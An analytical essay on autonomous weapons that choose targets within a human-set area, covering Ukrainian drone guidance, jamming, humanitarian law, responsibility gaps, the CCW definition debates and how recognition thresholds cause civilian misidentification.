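# Weapons that choose their target inside an area set by a human: terminal guidance, oversight and responsibility

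## How a guided strike works and which rules govern it

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to reach the station and that its onboard software then chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

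A guided weapon corrects its course after launch. In most of the guided drones now flying over Ukraine, a person chooses the target before software takes over the steering. The Zaporizhzhia drone instead had an area order, which specifies a place and the kinds of object to attack there, but not the individual object. The usual definitions class a weapon that carries out such an order as an autonomous weapon system. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives two of these definitions. For the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, so its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The US military's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets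 without further operator input. Both definitions depend on target selection, which means choosing the individual object to attack, and not on how sophisticated the software is. A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a pilot's choice.

### From the choice of a target to the count of results

How much people settle before launch varies widely. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, described how he prepares for strikes deep inside Russia in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, draws largely on interviews and events from 2024. For each mission he receives a document of 15 to 20 pages with satellite imagery, radar data, the air defences on the way and a minute-by-minute plan. He doesn't know the analysts who write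 it. By contrast, the crew of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft whose pilot steers by watching its camera picture, may launch with only an area to search and find its target on arrival.

At launch, the crew decides whether and when to fly, what explosive charge the drone carries, and what the software may do at the end of the flight. One widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, requires a PIN before each mission to activate its targeting function. The PIN is meant to make captured drones useless to the enemy, but it also means that someone deliberately switches the function on. For a drone with no radio or cable control link, launch is the last human act that affects the strike.

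On the flight to the area, a pilot may steer the drone by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it, or an autopilot may follow a stored route. The routes of Ukraine's long-range drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to get around Russian air defences, according to CSIS. Where satellite navigation fails, an onboard computer can compare the camera's view of the ground with stored images. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has documented such a system, called Susanin, on a recent Russian Geran-4 drone. As long as a link to the drone holds, a person can still change the target or call off the attack.

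In the terminal phase, the last part of the flight, the weapon steers onto its target. NPR reporters watched a test of this in a field outside Kyiv for *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot used an ordinary control stick to fly a Lupynis TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. He selected a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. On this model, the software takes over for the last 500 metres. CSIS saw an earlier demonstration by the same firm and reports that one algorithm tracks the target, another handles the flight, and a neural network (software that has learned from example images) keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

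This is an operator-selected lock, also known as last-mile targeting. The machine's part is modest, and the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares it to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. With the VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections to the drone's course during the dive if the radio link still works.

Under an area order, the software does the part of the job that the pilot in the field did by eye. Before it can lock on, it has to find objects in the camera picture, identify each one, and compare the result with a target profile, the learned or written description of what counts as a target.

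Nobody makes a decision at the moment of impact, but the weapon's precision still matters because a weapon that misses its target hits something else. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably strike the tank or the trench, but not necessarily its weak spot.

After a strike, people try to find out what happened. Ukrainian units file their results in a system called Mission Control, and the data are used to plan later missions. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's count, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Active use of the system began only in March, and the count includes reconnaissance and supply runs, so the rise is better evidence of more reporting than of more fighting. Assessment comes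 too late for anyone the strike has killed, but it lets commanders notice that a weapon hits the wrong things and retrain or withdraw it. This is harder with a drone that transmits nothing, because it sends back no picture of its last seconds and its own side must learn the result some other way.

### Why jamming moves decisions into the last seconds

A pilot needs to send commands to the drone and receive video from it. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting on the same frequencies. A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign Secret told The Kyiv Independent that if the drone's signal is a song, the crude method is to play something else through a much bigger speaker, and the better method is to add a second rapper at the same speed as the first. Depending on its programming, a jammed drone may fly on or turn back to the last place where it had a good signal. Secret's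 unit has learned to switch its jammer on and off so that a drone that turns back circles until its fuel runs out. His soldiers also practise spoofing, which means sending the drone false commands that appear to come from its operator.

The link often fails at the very end of the flight, mostly because defenders place jammers next to whatever they want to protect. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable objects. A drone approaching at 100 km/h would cross that distance in about seven to eleven seconds, just when a pilot would have to line up the hit. A lock from 500 metres out solves the problem because the pilot chooses the target before the drone enters the jammed area, and the software needs no radio link inside it.

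Hills and buildings can also cut the signal when they come between the drone and its pilot. CSIS reports signal lags of two to three seconds, in which time a lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres from where the pilot sees it.

Onboard steering seems to raise success rates considerably, though the numbers come from soldiers and manufacturers rather than controlled trials. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage only 30 to 50 percent. CSIS puts the rate with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, cited a rise from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade that uses his products, and called the result preliminary. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the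 start of the year, according to the Hindustan Times. That figure measures how far the technology has spread, not how much it improves a single drone.

All of this supports letting software steer the weapon, but it is a weaker argument for letting software choose the target, because a pilot can still lock onto a target if the picture is usable long enough to select one. Where jamming covers a whole district, or the target is beyond radio range, the pilot can't do this. The attacker can then either aim at fixed coordinates and hit whatever is there, or let the software look for a target.

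There are other ways to avoid jamming, however. Russia has used fibre-optic drones at scale, which are controlled through a trailing cable that can't be jammed, and has built mesh networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. So there are also other motives for striking without a pilot watching. A drone with no control link doesn't reveal the location of its operator, and pilots have become prime targets in this war. Ukraine is also short of people, and one pilot can watch only so many screens. Azhnyuk also cited speed, telling NPR that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes or longer. That may be a good reason when the target is an incoming missile, but it is much less obvious for a fixed target such as a petrol station.

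### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, regulates attacks. The Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that this term covers acts of violence against an adversary in defence as well as offence, so an army that uses drones to hold its own territory has the same duties as an invader. The ICRC names three basic rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. These rules are set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and are also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, an attack must satisfy all three to be lawful.

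Suppose a drone crew wants to destroy an army fuel lorry.

Distinction means that the crew may attack the lorry but not the milk tanker behind it. The lorry is a military objective, an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An object must meet both conditions. An army lorry that has been rusting in a field for two years may well meet neither, while a civilian lorry that carries shells to the front can meet both, so an object's appearance is only evidence of its status. Distinction also applies to the choice of weapon. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on IHL, notes that the law prohibits means and methods with which it is impossible to tell civilian from military targets.

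If the fuel lorry parks beside a crowded market, it is still a military objective, but proportionality forbids the strike when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Watchlist, a group concerned with children in war, takes this wording from the ICRC's study of customary law. The test compares the civilian harm the attacker expects with the military advantage the attacker expects. A strike is therefore not disproportionate merely because it kills more people than anybody could have foreseen. A reckless strike remains unlawful even if the market happens to be empty.

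Precautions are practical steps to limit harm. The crew can wait until the lorry leaves the market, or use a smaller charge. It must also do what is feasible to verify that the lorry is what it seems to be. Diakonia says the attacker must suspend the attack if new information suggests it would be unlawful. A pilot with a live picture who sees a school bus pull up can steer the drone into a field. With a silent drone, nobody on the attacking side can act on anything learned after launch, so meeting the duty depends mostly on what people did beforehand.

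### Four questions about one death

Suppose a crew sends a drone to an army depot under an area order for military lorries. The software mistakes an ambulance for a lorry, and the strike kills the ambulance driver. The question of who is responsible may mean any of four things.

They may want to know who caused the death. The drone, the crew that launched it, the commander who ordered the mission and the engineers who trained the software all did. But someone can cause a death and be completely innocent, as when a motorist has an unforeseeable stroke at the wheel and kills a pedestrian.

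On most accounts, a person deserves moral blame only if he knew or should have known what might happen, and had enough control to prevent it. By that standard, a commander who had read that the software confuses ambulances with lorries is much more to blame for hitting an ambulance than one whose staff had tested for this error and found nothing.

Legal liability has its own rules, which differ for individuals, states and manufacturers. A criminal court examines an individual's actions and state of mind. A state can owe compensation for what its armed forces did even if no individual is guilty of a crime. A manufacturer might face a civil claim under another test.

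The last question is who is held to account in practice. Even when someone is guilty, that doesn't happen automatically, because somebody has to investigate, obtain evidence, and have the power to punish or to compel payment.

The complaint that nobody is responsible can refer to a responsibility gap or an accountability gap. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the moral or legal conditions for blame. An accountability gap is a harm for which no person or body is in practice made to answer, whether or not someone is to blame. Either can occur without the other. If an officer knowingly orders a strike on a hospital and his government protects him, there is an accountability gap but no responsibility gap, because the officer is to blame. If an army jails a junior operator for a fatal error that nobody could have foreseen, someone has answered for the death, but the responsibility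 gap remains because nobody was to blame. Compensation from a state can also close an accountability gap without showing that any person was to blame.

A responsibility gap, if there is one, comes from how the weapon works and how people use it. According to Kramer, a system that derives its rules from data can handle situations its makers did not anticipate, and for the same reason no one can fully predict what it will do. The worry about a gap rests on this unpredictability. Azhnyuk told NPR that in the end a human decides how to use any tool. Neither remark settles whether a gap exists. A commander who can't predict which object a drone will hit may still know that it sometimes hits the wrong kind of object, and a person who decides to use a tool isn't to blame for every result.

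Lost evidence is one of the more ordinary causes of accountability gaps. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell what the drone's software had been trained to attack because the module they recovered was unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software so that an enemy who recovers the wreckage can't reverse-engineer it. If Russia does the same, future investigators may recover a computer board but have no way to learn what target profile it carried.

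## What the operator decides and what is left to the machine

A crew that wants to destroy a fuel lorry at an army depot can give a drone its order in several ways, and each leaves a different share of the choice to the software. From the most specific to the least, the order could be:

- Hit the point at these coordinates.
- Hit the lorry that the pilot has marked on the screen.
- Hit the building in these photographs.
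- Search the depot and hit a fuel lorry.
- Search the depot and hit a rocket launcher, or failing that a fuel lorry, or failing that a storage shed.

An order to search the depot is an area order, whether it names one kind of object or several.

To test how much the crew has decided, we can keep the order the same, change what is in the depot, and see whether the point of impact moves, and to which object. If the same order would have destroyed one lorry on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, the crew did not choose which lorry to destroy.

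### The test applied to each order

A drone with fixed coordinates flies to the same point whatever stands there. If the fuel lorry leaves and an ambulance parks in its place, the drone hits the ambulance. Army Technology describes an artillery fuse from the American firm Northrop Grumman that steers a shell to a GPS position. If civilians are near the target, the operator can set the fuse to disarm if the shell misses that position by more than 150 metres. This protects people from a stray shell, but not people who walk up to the target position after the gun has fired. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari puts cruise missiles that fly to preset coordinates in the same group, because they cannot select a target.

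When the operator locks the drone onto a target, the impact is tied to that one object. If the marked lorry drives off, the drone follows it. If ten more lorries of the same model park around it, the drone still heads for the marked one as long as the tracking holds. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat this last-mile targeting separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They argue that a criticism of one kind of military system often doesn't apply to another. For example, the objection that a machine picks its own victims has little force against a drone that follows a lorry a pilot has marked.

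Photographs of one building ideally match only that building. The Kyiv Independent reports a trial of this kind of order in western Ukraine, with a civilian car as the practice target. An American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed the car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to search for the car. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the D4 off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without the operators taking control. A bus parked next to the car shouldn't change where the D4 hits, but a second car of the same model and colour might. Hitting that second car would be a mistake, because the operators had chosen a particular one.

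A drone ordered to strike fuel lorries in an area carries out the order by hitting any fuel lorry there. If the only lorry at a depot has left from the north gate and another has arrived at the south gate, the drone hits the new one and fulfils the order equally well. If both lorries are present, the drone might choose the first one its camera detects, the nearest, or the one that best fits the target profile, and the crew may not know which rule it uses.

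With a ranked list, the kind of object the drone attacks can also change. If fuel lorries rank above sheds, the drone destroys a shed when the depot contains only sheds, but attacks a lorry if one drives in. Even if people wrote the ranking, its result depends on everything in the area, which the crew can't see at launch. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon made by the Israeli firm Rafael, allows orders of roughly this kind. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's study, the weapon learns the features of several target types before a strike and matches them with its camera images. Its users decide in advance whether it may go on to secondary targets.

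Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone could have attacked something other than the propane tanks depends on how many kinds of object its target profile covered.

### Lost locks, named sites and missiles that search

In practice, the software may lose the marked lorry when it drives under trees. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a branch can make them lose the target. The founder of The Fourth Law told The Kyiv Independent that the company's newer software can recognise the target again when it comes out of the shade. To do this, software needs a description that still fits the lorry from a new angle and in different light. That description may also fit the lorry behind it, in which case the software may direct the weapon at a vehicle that nobody marked.

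That is a tracking error, because the pilot chose a target and the drone hit something else. It would be different if the makers had programmed the drone to attack any similar lorry whenever it lost the original. A crew that knowingly launches such a drone has given it a lock with an area order as a fallback. The chance of finding a wrong lorry depends largely on how far and how long the software may search. A drone that looks for half a second within a few metres of where the lorry vanished is unlikely to find a wrong one on an empty road, while a drone that may circle over a lorry park for ten minutes could easily find one.

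With a named building, the point of impact can move without any change of target. Say the order is to hit a particular warehouse and the software steers for the largest window. If someone bricks up the window, the drone may hit the door instead, but it still hits the warehouse. Sari treats adjustments of this sort as refining the point of impact and not as selecting a target. (Hence the second half of the test, which asks to which object the impact moves.)

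A petrol station is a harder case, because it is a site with tanks, pumps, a shop and customers' cars on it. One could describe the Zaporizhzhia strike as an attack on a station, with the software merely picking the aim point, or as an attack on an object at the station that the software picked. Which description fits better depends partly on what the planners knew. If they had studied pictures of the site, found the propane tanks and decided to destroy them, the software only had to find what they had already chosen. If they had marked a station on a map and relied on software trained to recognise tanks, they had chosen only a place and a kind of object. The account that officials and experts gave the New York Times seems closer to the second scenario.

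A weapon can carry out an area order without cameras or neural networks. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle while searching for a target, and a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. If a radar in the east of the search area is switched off and another in the west is switched on, the Harpy strikes in the west instead. So the Harpy selects its target, even though people have decided in advance that hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the library and set how close a match must be. A radar signal is at least a fairly narrow target description, since far fewer things transmit like an air-defence radar than look like a lorry.

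The American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but Sari classifies it differently because the crew fire it at a particular radar they have already identified.

The same weapon can leave the choice of target to the operator or largely to the machine, depending on how it is used. A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its crew after launch, and some models lock on only in flight, so the crew fires at a ship or vehicle that the missile can't yet detect. In a 2025 paper for UN talks, which Sari quotes, the United States argued that an operator generally fires such a missile when he expects it to find and lock onto the target he intends to strike. On this view the operator still chooses the target, because he has planned the shot so that the missile's sensor is likely to find only one candidate. If a second ship sails into the search area, the missile may hit that one instead,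 contrary to his expectation. If the crew deliberately widens the search so that the missile may attack any ship of a certain type, the missile comes close, as Sari notes, to being a weapon that selects its own target.

### The official definitions, word by word

The ICRC and US definitions both depend on target selection, but they exclude the human differently. The ICRC's wording is "without human intervention", while the US directive uses "once activated" and "without further intervention by an operator". States have worked on a third wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The Chair of their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) kept a running draft, called the rolling text. In June 2026 it described a weapon whose components "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator.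 The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, had called an earlier version of the CCW wording similar to the US definition.

These definitions agree on the five orders at the depot, and their wording matters mainly in harder cases. An operator who gives the weapon coordinates, locks it onto a target or supplies photographs of one building has chosen what to attack. If the order is to search the depot, the weapon selects the object to attack and counts as autonomous.

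Only the US definition has the words "once activated" and "further", which mean that nothing a person does before activating the weapon counts as intervention. Setting the area and listing the targets beforehand therefore doesn't take a drone out of the definition. The ICRC's phrase "without human intervention" is looser and could be read to exclude any weapon launched by a human, but the ICRC explains that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds applied this point to target profiles in evidence to a House of Lords committee. She said that with a generalised profile "the user actually isn't choosing a specific target", so it is a mistake to credit such weapons with the accuracy of precision weapons.

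Hinds added that the category could include a landmine. Sari would leave mines out, because a mine doesn't compare possible targets and only reacts to whatever sets it off. The test gives Hinds some support, since a mine blows up whoever comes along. The disagreement matters little in Geneva, because states already regulate mines under a separate protocol.

A bigger difference concerns what a weapon can do and what people mean it to do. The US directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its purpose: once activated, it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A submission by the United States to the UN explains that its definitions focus on the function for which people use a machine, because technical criteria may soon be obsolete. (In the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), American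 officials had argued against negotiating a definition at all and preferred to identify characteristics.)

A drone may have software that can hunt for lorries by itself, but a crew that leaves that function off and always marks the target by hand. The drone is semi-autonomous if it is classified by the purpose for which the crew uses it, and autonomous if it is classified by capability. Under the purpose test, the weapon with the lock that jumps to the wrong lorry also remains semi-autonomous, because nobody intended the jump. However, this test lets an army own very capable weapons that are classed as only semi-autonomous. A capability test would class those weapons as autonomous, but it may also do the same to missiles that armies have used for decades.

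The phrase "specific target groups" is also ambiguous. If an operator orders a drone to attack the tanks in a certain valley, it is unclear whether he has selected a specific target group or only a class of target within an area. Nearly the same phrase later caused difficulty in Geneva.

States and the ICRC have disagreed about what it means to select a target. In 2015 the ICRC defined selection broadly enough to include searching for a target, detecting it, identifying it and tracking it. Britain took a narrower view in 2018, when it argued that the Phalanx, a naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, can detect a target from parameters set by its controller but can't both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The Chair of the GGE dropped "identify" from the rolling text in May 2025, reasoning that selection includes it. He restored it in December because some states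 insisted that identification is a separate phase of targeting.

Adding "identify" to "select and engage" can narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon. A government might argue that its soldiers identify the target when they write the target profile, so its weapon falls outside the definition. That argument would apply to every area order, because a person always describes the target beforehand. Sari would remove this risk by dropping "identify" and reading "select" broadly.

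### What became of the sentence on target parameters

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that when the Chair's team restored "identify", it added a sentence to keep the change from narrowing the definition. Under this sentence, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". A few observers at an online consultation in January thought the sentence inadequate. In March, some delegations worried instead that the definition would now include existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles.

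By June the sentence had become two, which Sari quotes. Under the first, a human's choice of a set of potential targets, or of their characteristics, does not exclude a weapon from the definition. The second excludes a weapon if the "personnel" who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves settled which particular target or group it will strike. Because "personnel" is broader than "operator", a weapon also falls outside the definition when a planner who never touches the controls chooses the specific target.

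On 3 September 2026, the Chair asked delegations to leave the paragraph alone for now because it might still change, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September.

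The December sentence seems to have survived in the longer form it had by June. The evidence is a statement the Chair made a few hours before the adoption, taken from a machine-made United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He read out how the group understood both sentences of the paragraph. He said that a class of targets within which the system itself determines which objects to attack comes under the first sentence and does not exclude a weapon. He said that the "specific group of targets" in the second sentence means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. On this reading, the tanks in the valley are a specific group if a scout has found them and the planners have decided to attack them, but only a class if the planners merely expect some tanks to be there.

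The Chair also treated capability as the test. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the purpose of a weapon's design or on its primary function. When he offered the floor, only Turkey spoke, and no state objected. Turkey took the description to be without prejudice to future understandings, and said that another paragraph allows for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

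His statement is good evidence of what the group meant, but it doesn't prove what the final wording was. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the report, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript of the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The two halves of the paragraph are also in tension, because a weapon has the same capability on every flight, while whether personnel have determined the specific target depends on the attack. The same missile can therefore fall outside the definition when a crew fires it at a ship the crew has identified, and inside it when the crew fires at any warship in a stretch of sea. That makes sense for judging a strike, but it is less helpful to a government that must classify a missile before buying any, when there is no attack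 to assess.

### Whether a class of objects is a target

The differences in drafting reflect a simpler disagreement about whether a crew that chooses an area and a class of objects has chosen its target.

There is a good case for the first view. People decide what kind of object to attack, where and when the weapon may look for it, and how closely an object must match the profile. The weapon can't add another kind of object, such as tractors, to its list. Sari, who doesn't fully accept this view, describes how much target selection NATO does before an attack planned in advance. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then investigate candidates, check the intelligence and check that each target is lawful. The targets that commanders approve go on a ranked list. He concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon,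 and that a definition can make it look automated only by ignoring what people contributed.

But Sari also gives the best reply, which is that people may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In NATO's procedure, the last step before an attack is to confirm that the object is the one on the list. Under an area order, the list contains no individual objects, so the weapon can only check whether something belongs to the target class.

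The two sides could agree about every fact of a strike and still disagree about who selected the target, because one uses "select" to mean choosing a description and the other uses it to mean choosing a particular object. If a valley has exactly one bridge, and the crew knows this, an order to hit a bridge in that valley does both. Fuel lorries move, so a crew that saw one in the area at dawn may launch its drone at noon when there are three, or when there is only a similar-looking milk tanker. An area order therefore leaves less to the machine when the objects are few, fixed and known to the planners.

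The better view is that a crew that specifies a class of objects has not chosen the individual target, because the same order, carried out without error, can destroy different things. The crew still makes an important decision, because it determines which things the weapon can destroy.

The definitions mostly reflect this. The ICRC's definition most clearly covers a weapon given an area order, because the user hasn't chosen the specific target. Under the US directive, the weapon is also autonomous unless the army can show that its order named a specific target group. The CCW definition, as the Chair reads it, covers the weapon unless the personnel had themselves determined the target or the particular group. To keep the Zaporizhzhia drone outside that definition, a Russian official would have to show that the planners had those propane tanks in mind, and not just tanks at a petrol station.

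A definition of autonomous weapons only settles which weapons a set of rules would cover, and falling within it doesn't by itself make a weapon illegal. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, therefore urged states to keep the definition broad. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would include a rocket launcher but not a civilian petrol station.

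## How onboard recognition picks the object, and how it errs

Ukraine's defence ministry has outlined how its "middle strike" drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front, reach an assigned area, find the right kind of object there and hit it. An operator controls the drone at first, and onboard systems take over when it reaches a designated square of the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*.

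### From a stored map to the final dive

The software first works out where the drone is by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land to stored satellite images. Some makers also use this method at the end of the flight. Irina Terekh, head of the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares the camera picture with a map to make the final correction.

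Inside the search area, the software detects objects by marking the parts of the picture that seem to contain one, usually with a box. It also classifies them by giving each box a label such as "car" or "tank". Many programs do both in one step. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, explains that engineers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled pictures, from which it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. Because nobody writes the rule for recognising a lorry, engineers can't simply look it up when the software mistakes something else for one.

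If several boxes carry the right label, the software has to rank them. UNN describes a drone that heads for whatever most closely matches an image in its memory. But the closest match may still be a bad one. In a car park with no lorries, one car will still look more like a lorry than the rest. The software therefore also needs a minimum degree of similarity, below which it does not attack.

Once the software selects an object, it marks it, tracks it from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone into its dive. It also has to aim for a point on the object, which small drones do only crudely.

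The ministry's account, as Euromaidan Press relays it, ends with the dive and doesn't cover what happens if nothing in the area matches. A drone can't circle forever, but it can fly home if it has the range, crash somewhere empty, or attack a worse match. The Harpy breaks off when the radar it is hunting goes silent, but a drone that has mistaken a parked car for its target gets no such signal to abort.

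### Scores and thresholds

The software gives each label a confidence score, often a percentage, that measures how well the object fits the label. The threshold is the lowest score at which the software treats the object as a target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes a drone starting its dive when a match is high enough "to trip the engagement threshold."

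Recognition software gives each object it identifies a confidence score, but a score of 80 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the software is right 80 percent of the time. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. He showed pictures of combat vehicles, each labeled with a percentage from the software, lower for those in the background and up to 90 percent for some near the camera. Finding out how often the software is right when it shows 80 percent requires testing it on pictures that it did not train on and whose contents are known.

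Suppose that a lorry half hidden by a tree scores 60 and a tractor in full view scores 65. A threshold of 70 rejects both, and any threshold low enough to accept the lorry also accepts the tractor. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the lorries that are dirty, distant or partly hidden, but it also mistakes more other things for lorries. Better software moves the scores of lorries and tractors further apart, but as long as they overlap, somebody has to choose between missed targets and false alarms.

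The price of a drone gives the attacker little reason to choose targets carefully. RFE/RL reports that the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, costs about $6,000. If such a drone can't come back, the attacker loses it whether it hits a lorry, hits a tractor or finds nothing, so attacking a doubtful object costs no extra money. A mistake harms the person on the tractor, so any reason to set a high threshold for attack has to come from the law, conscience or fear of hitting one's own side.

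### One lorry among 40 civilian vehicles

In an illustrative example, with numbers that describe no real weapon, one military lorry stands among 40 civilian vehicles. The software recognises the lorry with probability 0.9 and wrongly flags each civilian vehicle with probability 0.05.

The expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2.0. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. The expected number of correct detections is 0.9, so the lorry accounts for 0.9 of the 2.9 expected detections, or about 31 percent. The table also shows the results for fewer vehicles, a higher threshold, and software that makes a tenth as many false alarms.

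| Case | Lorry recognised | Each civilian vehicle flagged | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Lorry's share of expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 civilian vehicles | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 87% | 31% |
| 4 civilian vehicles | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 19% | 82% |
| 40 vehicles, higher threshold | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 33% | 64% |
| 40 vehicles, better software | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 18% | 82% |

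The chance that the drone hits the lorry depends on how it chooses among the vehicles it has flagged, so it is not the same as the 31 percent. If the drone comes across the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it hits the lorry about 39 percent of the time and a civilian vehicle about 60 percent of the time. With four civilian vehicles, it hits the lorry about 81 percent of the time and a civilian vehicle about 10 percent. A drone that surveys the whole area before attacking the vehicle with the highest score should do better, provided that real lorries usually score higher than vehicles mistaken for lorries.

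Errors often aren't independent, either. If 15 of the 40 vehicles are the same model of delivery van, the software may flag most of them or none. The expected number of false alarms is still 2.0, but more flights will have none and some will have many.

The worst case is when the lorry has already left the area. The 40 civilian vehicles still produce an expected 2.0 false alarms, and every detection is wrong. A drone that attacks whatever passes the threshold then has an 87 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle.

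The size and content of the area affect the expected number of false alarms as much as the software does. Cutting the number of civilian vehicles from 40 to 4 reduces expected false alarms exactly as much as cutting the software's error rate per vehicle tenfold. Engineers may need years to make that improvement, while a crew can sometimes get the same result by picking a smaller area or a quieter hour. A buyer can't tell from a low advertised error rate per object how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing, because that also depends on where the buyer sends it.

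### What leads the software to the wrong object

A detector works best on scenes like those it was trained on. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the differences that make detectors perform worse in a new place. Infrared cameras help at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes the same problem with infrared images, which also vary with place, weather and time of day. Euromaidan Press reports that snow alone can cause errors in a model trained on too few kinds of weather.

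Armies also disguise their vehicles to confuse recognition software. Russian forces have painted zebra stripes on lorries, which puts them "out of distribution", as Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL, meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures the software trained on. A human still recognises the lorries easily, but the software needs retraining on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians can then change the pattern.

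Missing the lorry can still endanger civilians, because a drone with an area order keeps searching. Suppose painted stripes cut the chance of recognising the lorry in the example from 0.9 to 0.3. The 40 civilian vehicles are as likely to trigger false alarms as before, so the lorry's share of expected detections falls from 31 to 13 percent, and the civilian vehicles' share rises from 69 to 87 percent.

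Published claims conflict on how well machine vision handles decoys. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported in 2024 that fake Ukrainian rocket launchers and radars routinely tricked Russian drone operators and artillery officers, and that machine vision was even easier to deceive. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. CSIS likewise credits AI software with countering decoys that fool the human eye. None of these accounts includes test results. They could all be right about different equipment, since a thermal camera may show that a fake launcher has no warm engine, while an ordinary camera can't. Hitting a decoy mainly wastes a drone, unless people are nearby.

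Look-alike objects are more dangerous for civilians. De Cubber's example is a school bus: if engineers train an algorithm on military buses, it must not extend the category to school buses. That pulls against the remedy for striped paint. Software that still recognises a lorry in any colours, at any angle and half covered by a net has to accept a wide range of appearances, and more civilian vehicles will fall inside that range. Ukraine's middle-strike drones have hit lorries on roads that civilian and military traffic share, where this matters most. (A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes.)

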